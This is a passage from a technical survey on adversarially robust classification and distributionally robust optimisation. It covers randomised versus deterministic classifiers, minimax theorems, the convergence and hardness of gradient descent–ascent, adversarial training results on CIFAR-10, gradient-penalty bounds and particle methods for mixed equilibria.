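In the two-by-two example, e₁, e₂ and r are all 1, and the formula gives ½. In Meunier and colleagues' example, r is ½ and the formula gives ¾. An 80–20 mixture can never be the only optimum. Making one classifier very weak, as Boosted Adversarial Training does, makes the condition on r hard to meet. With e₁ = 0.58 and e₂ = 1, r would have to exceed 0.42 but cannot exceed 0.58. Attacks often transfer between networks, which keeps r small.

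Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore train networks that are all robust but have different weaknesses. They start with an adversarially trained network, then train each new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network. On CIFAR-10, under an improved version of ARC, a random mixture of five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for one network. A mixture of five networks trained adversarially from different random starts, with no attempt to make them differ, reached 45.8%, so most of the gain came from having several robust networks.

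Averaging the networks' outputs worked about as well as choosing among them at random. With four ResNet-20 networks, a deterministic ensemble trained for averaging reached 46.3% accuracy and the randomised one 46.4%. Random choice needs the same memory but only a quarter of the computation, because it runs one network per input. A stronger attack could lower these accuracies.

### Equilibria with all possible classifiers

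If the decision-maker may use any classifier, Meunier and colleagues' example has an equilibrium without randomisation, in which the decision-maker predicts −1 everywhere and nature moves every +1 input to 0. Predicting −1 everywhere has an error rate of ½ whatever nature does, lower than the mixture's ¾. Nature's strategy guarantees an error rate of ½ because the two labels are equally likely at 0.

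*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia et al., 2023) shows that, with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one whose worst-case error rate is at least as low. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier predicts +1 at x. For each threshold u between 0 and 1, let Dᵤ be the deterministic classifier that predicts +1 where p(x) > u. On an input with the label −1, the randomised classifier's worst error probability is the largest p within nature's reach, which is also the share of thresholds u for which Dᵤ errs somewhere within reach. The same holds for the label +1. The randomised classifier's worst-case error rate is therefore the average of the worst-case error rates of the classifiers Dᵤ, so at least one Dᵤ does no worse than the randomised classifier.

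In the example on the line, thresholds below ½ give an error rate of 1, and the others give the constant classifier with an error rate of ½. The average error rate is ¾, as it should be. In the two-by-two example, a threshold below ½ gives a classifier that is right at both a and b, but that classifier was not available, so the coin was necessary.

Several minimax theorems use this freedom, so they need no randomisation over parameters. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) proves that, with two classes, a deterministic equilibrium exists if the decision-maker can label any measurable set of inputs +1. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extends the theory from error rates to the smooth losses used in training. Its decision-maker can choose any measurable scoring function, including one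 with infinite scores. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) allows any number of classes. Its decision-maker can assign any class probabilities at each input, and solving an optimal transport problem gives both players' strategies.

| Work | Available classifiers | Randomisation by the decision-maker | Result |
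|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Signs of continuous functions | None | No equilibrium if nature pays a fee |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any family with parameters θ | Over θ | Equal values, and an equilibrium if a best mixture exists |
| Pydi and Jog | All measurable two-class classifiers | None | Equilibrium |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | All measurable scoring functions | None | Equal values for smooth losses |
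| García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim | All measurable assignments of class probabilities | At each input | Equal values with any number of classes |

The result of Pinot and colleagues does not contradict that of Pydi and Jog, because only the former charge nature a fee.

With three classes, randomising can help even if every classifier is available. Put three equally likely inputs with different labels at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε. Nature can move any two of them to their midpoint, but it cannot bring all three together. A deterministic classifier can be right about only one of the two labels at each midpoint. An input is safe only if the classifier outputs its label at both neighbouring midpoints, so at most one input is safe and the worst-case error rate is at least ⅔. A classifier that chooses between the two labels with equal probability at each midpoint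 reduces the worst-case error rate to ½. Nature can guarantee an error rate of at least ½ by dividing each input's probability evenly between its two midpoints, so these two strategies form an equilibrium.

How much randomisation can reduce the error depends on how the classes lie relative to one another. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco-Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to find conditions on the data that are necessary for randomisation to help. They also construct distributions for which randomisation substantially reduces the optimal error.

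These conditions may matter little for standard image tests. Meunier and colleagues point out that if inputs from two classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has a worst-case error rate of zero, so randomisation is unnecessary. The same argument works for more classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are separated by much more than 2ε at the usual ε of 8/255. A perfect deterministic classifier therefore exists in principle for those images, and mixtures of networks can improve on single networks there only because training has not found one.

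## Neural networks: what gradient descent–ascent finds

A neural network's loss is nonconvex in its weights θ, and nature's problem is usually nonconcave in the data point z, so the convex programs and one-dimensional searches of the earlier sections no longer apply. Gradient descent–ascent (GDA), which steps the weights downhill and the data points uphill on the same loss, can still run because it needs only gradients. But it is less clear where GDA ends up, and it can fail even when the loss is simple.

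### Spiralling away from an equilibrium

Let the decision-maker choose a number x and nature a number y, with the loss xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), because against any nonzero number the other player could gain without limit. With step size η, GDA repeats

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx,

using the old values on both right-hand sides. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

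The distance therefore grows at every step unless the players start at the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, it grows by about 0.5% per step, or 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the origin forever, as Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) recall in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*.

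Small changes to the algorithm help in this game. If nature responds to the new x instead of the old one, the players stay on an ellipse around the origin, and the average of their choices approaches (0, 0). The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original point. With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin falls to 0.7% of its initial value in 1,000 steps.

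Averaging also worked for the stock orders, but it relies on a loss that is convex in θ. With neural networks, averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad network.

### Hardness of the general problem

A game with a nonconvex loss may have no equilibrium, so theorists usually look for an approximate stationary point, where neither player can change the loss in its favour, to first order, by more than a small number ζ. When there is only a minimiser, gradient descent finds such a point with on the order of 1/ζ² gradients, because each step lowers the loss and a loss that is bounded below cannot keep falling by more than a fixed amount. GDA has no such measure of progress, because each player can undo the other's gains.

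*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies local min-max solutions, where neither player can improve the loss by more than a set amount within a small neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is small enough, a solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is to start at one end of a path in an exponentially large network and find another end. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game is equally hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem.

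Their proof needed coupled constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Such constraints can make a problem hard by themselves. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness even for bilinear losses, which include xy, when the two players face different constraints. In DRO, however, the decision-maker may choose any θ in Θ and nature any Q in the ambiguity set, regardless of what the other chooses.

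Two papers from 2026 proved hardness without the coupling. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses a point in a cube. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved a lower bound that needs no unproven assumptions about complexity classes. Any algorithm that learns about the loss only through its values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even if ζ shrinks only polynomially with the dimension and computation between queries is unlimited. The second paper lists generative adversarial networks, robustness to attacks and language models among the applications of min-max problems.

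*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the min-max problem is CLS-hard even when each player chooses a single number. The class CLS contains the problem of finding a stationary point by gradient descent. This hardness concerns answers with many correct digits, since a grid search can solve the two-number problem to moderate accuracy.

These worst-case results show that a guarantee for GDA has to assume something more about the loss, but not that training any particular network is hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs for problems without coupled constraints use very complicated functions.

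DRO has some extra structure because the expected loss is linear, and therefore concave, in Q. For losses that are nonconvex in θ but concave in nature's choice, Bernasconi and colleagues report that the number of queries needed to find a suitable local solution grows only polynomially with the dimension and 1/ζ. But the dimension here is the number of coordinates that describe Q, which can be enormous. For images of 28 × 28 black or white pixels, Q would need a probability for each of 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶. GDA instead moves a manageable number of data points, but the loss is not concave in their positions, so the result does not apply.

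### Making transport expensive

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) obtained reliable gradients by fixing the price of transport instead of nature's budget. Cheng and colleagues describe their method as solving

min over θ of the average over x of max over v of { ℓ(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ) },

where x is an original data point and v is the place to which nature moves it. The price λ of the earlier sections is 1/(2γ), so a larger γ makes transport cheaper.

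Suppose the loss curves upward in v by at most ρ. The penalty curves by 1/γ, so if γ < 1/ρ, nature's objective is strongly concave and has a single peak v*. Gradient ascent in an inner loop finds this peak. As with linear predictors, the gradient in θ is then the average of the ordinary loss gradients at the points v*. The game reduces to minimising over θ, which is still a nonconvex problem, but one whose gradients can be computed reliably.

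For example, suppose the decision-maker guesses a direction θ, measured in radians, and the only data point is the direction 0. Nature rotates that point to v, and the loss is 1 − cos(θ − v), which is 0 for a correct guess and 2 for the opposite direction. The loss is nonconvex in θ and nonconcave in v, with ρ = 1.

At γ = 0.5 and θ = 0, nature's objective is 1 − cos v − v². Its only peak is at v = 0, so nature leaves the data unchanged, and (0, 0) is an equilibrium. At γ = 2, the objective is 1 − cos v − v²/4, which has a local minimum at v = 0 and two equal peaks at v = ±1.90 (about ±109°), where nature's net gain is 0.421.

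The condition that makes gradients reliable also limits nature to small changes. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so a data point moves by γ times the slope of the loss. When γ < 1/ρ, this move is shorter than the steepest slope of the loss divided by ρ. In the example, nature cannot turn the direction by 1 radian or more.

A user of this method chooses the penalty on distance and can compute the budget afterwards. If nature's best reply has an average squared distance of ε, then it is a worst-case distribution for the budget ε, by the duality argument in the first section.

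### Nature's strategy as a map

When the penalty for moving data is small, the inner loop's maximization problem may have several local maxima. Cheng and colleagues replace the loop with a single step of GDA and represent nature's strategy as a transport map T, which sends each data point x to T(x). A map is enough if the reference distribution has a density, because nature can imitate splitting the mass at a single point by sending nearby points to different places.

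One iteration makes two updates from the current θ and T:

- θ ← θ − τ × the average of ∂ℓ(θ, T(x))/∂θ
- T(x) ← T(x) + η [ ∂ℓ(θ, v)/∂v at v = T(x), minus (T(x) − x)/γ ].

The second update pushes each data point towards higher loss, while the penalty pulls it back towards its original position. With a finite training set, the algorithm stores one moving point vᵢ for each sample xᵢ, and each vᵢ starts at xᵢ.

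The convergence theorem replaces concavity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Write h(v) for nature's objective at a data point and h* for its maximum. The condition requires a constant μ > 0 such that

½ ‖∇h(v)‖² ≥ μ (h* − h(v)) for every v.

Wherever the slope is zero, the right side must also be zero, so nature cannot get stuck at a local peak or a saddle. The function −(v² + 3 sin² v) satisfies the condition without being concave. The condition fails in the direction game with γ = 2 and θ = 0, because the slope is zero at v = 0 although nature could gain 0.421 elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also assume each data point has only one best destination.

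Let l₀ bound how fast the gradient of the loss can change, let l = l₀ + 1/γ, and let κ = l/μ. The theorem uses a step size η of order 1/l for nature and a much smaller τ, of order 1/(κ²l), for the decision-maker. Nature's map then stays close to its best reply, so θ moves approximately down the slope of the worst-case objective. Within on the order of

κ²l/ζ²

iterations, at least one iterate has a worst-case gradient no larger than ζ. At that iterate the game's own gradients are also small, at most √2 ζ for the decision-maker and ζ/κ for nature. Halving ζ takes four times as many iterations.

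The constants also affect the bound on the number of iterations. In the direction game, l₀ = 2. At γ = 0.5, μ = 1 and κ = 4, so κ²l = 64. At γ = 0.9, close to the point where nature's objective stops being concave, μ falls to 0.11 and κ²l rises to about 2,440, which makes the bound about 38 times as large.

GDA is not necessarily the fastest method for such games. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026), the version of GDA that estimates gradients from random samples is suboptimal.

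Convergence also depends on the players' relative step sizes. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a game in which both players' objectives satisfy a PL condition, yet GDA with infinitely small steps circles the equilibrium. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) cites an earlier theorem by Yang and colleagues that alternating GDA converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate under the same condition. The results are compatible because the theorem lets one player take much smaller steps than the other, while Mourrat's players move at the same speed.

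### A stationary point, and no more

Cheng and colleagues call their guarantees global because the algorithm can start anywhere. The theorem shows only that the algorithm finds an approximate stationary point.

Under the PL condition, nature has reached its maximum at any exact stationary point, where the slope is zero, but the decision-maker may not have minimised its loss. In the direction game with γ = 0.5, the point θ = π, v = 0 is stationary and satisfies all the conditions. Yet the decision-maker is pointing in exactly the wrong direction and has the maximum loss of 2, which turning round would reduce to 0. A small disturbance would push GDA away from this point, but a nonconvex loss can also have poor local minima that GDA does not escape when disturbed, like the one for the capped hinge loss.

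Without the PL condition, nature's strategy at a stationary point may also fail to be a best response. At γ = 2, (0, 0) is still stationary, but it is not an equilibrium, because nature could raise its net gain from 0 to 0.421 with a large move if θ stayed at 0. If both players use the same small step size, GDA still converges to (0, 0) from nearby, because θ follows v closely enough to remove nature's incentive to move further. Both gradients then shrink to zero, as they would at an equilibrium. If nature's step size is more than twice the decision-maker's, (0, 0) becomes unstable, and GDA leaves it after any small disturbance.

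### Min-max or max-min

GDA uses the same gradients whether nature moves second or first, so the step sizes affect which problem it approximates. It approximates the min-max problem when nature takes larger steps than the decision-maker, and the max-min problem when the decision-maker takes larger steps. The table shows the value of each problem in the direction game with γ = 2, after subtracting the transport penalty.

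| Allowed strategies | Min-max value | Max-min value |
|---|---|---|
| Each player picks one direction | 0.421 | 0 |
| Nature may split the data point | 0.421 | 0.383 |
| Both players may randomise | 0.383 | 0.383 |

If nature has to pick one direction first, the decision-maker copies it and nature gains nothing. If nature can split the data point, it moves half of it 90 degrees to each side. Every guess then has an expected loss of 1, and the penalty is (π/2)²/4, or 0.617, so nature's net gain is 0.383. The decision-maker can limit nature to the same net gain by guessing 0 degrees with a probability of about 0.89 and the opposite direction otherwise. These strategies form an equilibrium.

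The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues corresponds to the game in the first row, because it gives each training sample a single destination. They prove that if each data point has a unique best destination and the PL condition holds, nature's best map is continuous with a bounded slope, so points that start close together stay fairly close. Under these assumptions, a density does not restore the split. The map's regularity makes it learnable by a neural network, but rules out the mixed strategies that the equilibria in the earlier sections relied on.

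Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two orders of play can have different solutions, although they share stationary points. For the max-min problem, they prove the same 1/ζ² rate if the loss, averaged over the moved data, is strongly convex in θ. This condition is weaker than convexity at every data point, but it must hold for every map the algorithm visits, which they assume.

When even the average is nonconvex, they replace nature's gradient step with a proximal step, which partly optimises T while penalising large departures from the current map. The relevant curvature in θ for a step of size s is then the average of

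ℓ_θθ + ℓ_θv [(1/s + 1/γ)I − ℓ_vv]⁻¹ ℓ_vθ,

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. For small enough s the second term is never negative. If a change in v strongly affects the decision-maker's gradient, this term can outweigh negative curvature in ℓ_θθ. The rate is again 1/ζ², but each iteration requires solving an optimisation problem for T.

### Regression, digits and photographs

In a regression test with 200 points in the plane, GDA took 751 iterations at γ = 0.5 to bring both gradients below 0.00001. The method with an inner loop needed 752 iterations and reached the same stationary point, but it evaluated nature's gradients 1,078 times, compared with 751 for GDA. The gradients shrank exponentially, much faster than the theorem guarantees, and they did so whether nature or the decision-maker had the larger step size.

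For images, Cheng and colleagues had nature change a short code for each image rather than its pixels. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into such a code and reconstructs the image from it. The code had 32 numbers for an MNIST digit and 256 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The classifier took the codes as input, and the transport cost was the squared distance between them. They then ran GDA for 20,000 batches, using 1,000 training digits or 2,000 training photographs. At the same time, they trained another network to reproduce the moves from xᵢ to vᵢ, so that nature's strategy would also apply to new images.

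The gradients fell steadily after a short initial phase. When Cheng and colleagues applied the learned map to test images, digits gradually turned into recognisable digits of other classes, and photographs also changed in meaningful ways. The map changed a test digit and its nearest training digit similarly, which suggests that it had learned more than a separate change for each training image.

These pictures have not been shown to be equilibrium strategies. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, and the main image experiments used equal step sizes for both players, so it is unclear whether they approximate the min-max or the max-min problem. They also used momentum, which the theorem does not cover. Nature's penalty in the MNIST experiment was weak (γ = 8), so its objective is concave only if the loss's upward curvature is below 0.125 everywhere. Otherwise the theorem depends on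 the PL condition, which Cheng and colleagues call somewhat strong.

The pictures also don't establish whether equilibrium play produces deceptive images. The autoencoder's decoder has learned to produce digits, so almost any large move between codes will look like a change of shape instead of noise. The linear digit classifier's least favourable distribution produced a false 3 without such a decoder. The displayed test images were also those with the largest pixel changes in their classes, so they show the map's most extreme effects, not its typical ones.

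### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, the usual defence for neural networks, also alternates between the players. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan et al., 2022) analyses a version in which each player makes a full best response, and shows that it may not converge, even for linear classifiers, if some features are weak enough for nature to reverse.

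Suppose one feature equals 0.1 for the label +1 and −0.1 for the label −1, and nature can shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, nature shifts it to −0.2 for the label +1 and 0.2 for the label −1. Refitting the classifier to these data makes the weight negative. Nature then shifts the feature the other way, to 0.4 and −0.4, and the next refit makes the weight positive again. In equilibrium, the classifier ignores the feature and nature moves it to 0 for both labels.

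In the game that Balcan and colleagues study, every Nash equilibrium has the same classifier. To find it, one writes nature's best reply as a formula in θ and minimises the resulting worst-case loss. For the feature above, a weight w contributes at most 0.1w − 0.3|w| to the margin after the attack. This is negative unless w = 0, so minimising the loss gives the feature zero weight. In their experiments, standard adversarial training failed to converge, while the equilibrium classifier was robust.

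The cycle comes from refitting completely to one attack. When nature has a unique best reply, the envelope theorem implies that a small gradient step against that reply reduces the worst-case loss. Neural network training takes such small steps, but against attacks that are only approximate best replies.

Even a well-behaved training loss does not ensure robustness on new data. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on test images peaks during training and then falls. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* attributes much of this decline to the difference between the training sample and the true distribution, so it gives nature two budgets: one for moving the data and another, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for reweighting the result.

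Only one of the paper's two equilibrium theorems, the one on Stackelberg equilibria, covers ordinary networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. If the allowed weights form a compact set, some network attains the lowest worst-case loss, but the theorem does not show that training finds it.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The attack takes ten gradient steps and can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

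| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein budget only | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Wasserstein and reweighting budgets | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

The second budget reduces how far accuracy falls from its peak, but stopping either of the other methods at its peak gives slightly higher accuracy under this attack. The second budget mainly helps when training runs to the end.

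### A gradient penalty instead of an adversary

One can also avoid computing nature's moves. Shafiee and colleagues bound the worst-case loss by the ordinary loss plus penalties on its derivatives with respect to the data. The bound holds for smooth losses that may be nonconvex. When the transport cost is at least the squared distance, it is

average loss + √ε × (root mean square of ‖∇ℓ‖∗) + (ε/2) K,

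where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to z, the averages are over the reference distribution, and K is the fastest rate at which this gradient can change.

The proof uses a Taylor expansion to show that moving a data point from ẑ to z raises its loss by at most ‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖∗‖z − ẑ‖ + ½K‖z − ẑ‖². This bound is then averaged over a transport plan within the budget. The mean squared distance is at most ε, so the second term contributes at most εK/2. The first term contributes at most √ε times the root mean square of the gradient norms, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The full theorem covers costs that grow like higher powers of distance and adds penalties on higher derivatives.

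In the squared-error example of the first section, the data are all at 0 and ε = 0.04. The average loss is θ², the gradient has size 2|θ| and K = 2. The bound is therefore θ² + 0.4|θ| + 0.04, which equals the worst-case loss found there. For the loss −z²/2 with the same data, nature's best choice is to leave everything at 0, so the worst-case loss is 0, but the bound is 0.02. Shafiee and colleagues use this loss, with a cubic cost, to show that their bound is exact only to first order in the Wasserstein radius.

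The bound holds at whatever θ training reaches, even a poor local minimum, and does not depend on how well an attack algorithm searched. It is hard to use for a neural network because K depends on the weights and rarely has a closed form. For the common ReLU networks, K is infinite because their gradients jump. Leaving out the last term gives a gradient penalty that is easy to compute, but the result is no longer a guarantee, only an approximation for small budgets. The penalty also gives no distribution for nature, so it cannot produce examples to inspect.

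### Searching for a mixed equilibrium

The direction game had an equilibrium once both players could randomise. Particle methods, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proposed in 2020, search for such equilibria by giving each player many points, called particles, instead of one. Each of the decision-maker's particles moves downhill on the loss averaged over nature's particles, and each of nature's particles moves uphill on the loss averaged over the decision-maker's. Every particle also receives a little random noise.

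In the limit of infinitely many particles, the noise corresponds to a reward for spreading out, measured by entropy. The game with this reward has a unique mixed equilibrium, which differs somewhat from an equilibrium of the original game. If the method converges, it converges to this unique equilibrium. In 2024 Wang and Chizat asked whether it always converges.

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed in 2026 that it does not. Their loss is

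αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12.

When α is large, the first term makes the players chase each other, as in the game xy. The other terms keep them from reaching the origin or escaping to infinity. Without noise, every path that does not start at the origin approaches a closed loop, which becomes a circle of radius 2 as α grows. If the noise is small enough, particles that start close together near the loop keep circling as a group.

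If both distributions start close enough to the equilibrium, however, they converge to it exponentially fast, as Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system*. Their theorem covers smooth losses on a space that wraps around, like the directions in the example. With N particles per player, the method approaches the equilibrium to within an error that shrinks as N grows, and it stays that close for a time exponential in N. They also report earlier proofs of convergence from any starting point when one player moves much faster than the other.

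How close gradient descent–ascent must start to the equilibrium depends on the game, and a user who does not know the equilibrium cannot check whether a start is close enough. The amount of computation is another obstacle for neural networks. Each of the decision-maker's particles is a complete set of weights, so 100 particles mean training 100 networks together. In a DRO game, nature would also need several particles for each training sample to split that sample's probability mass among different points.
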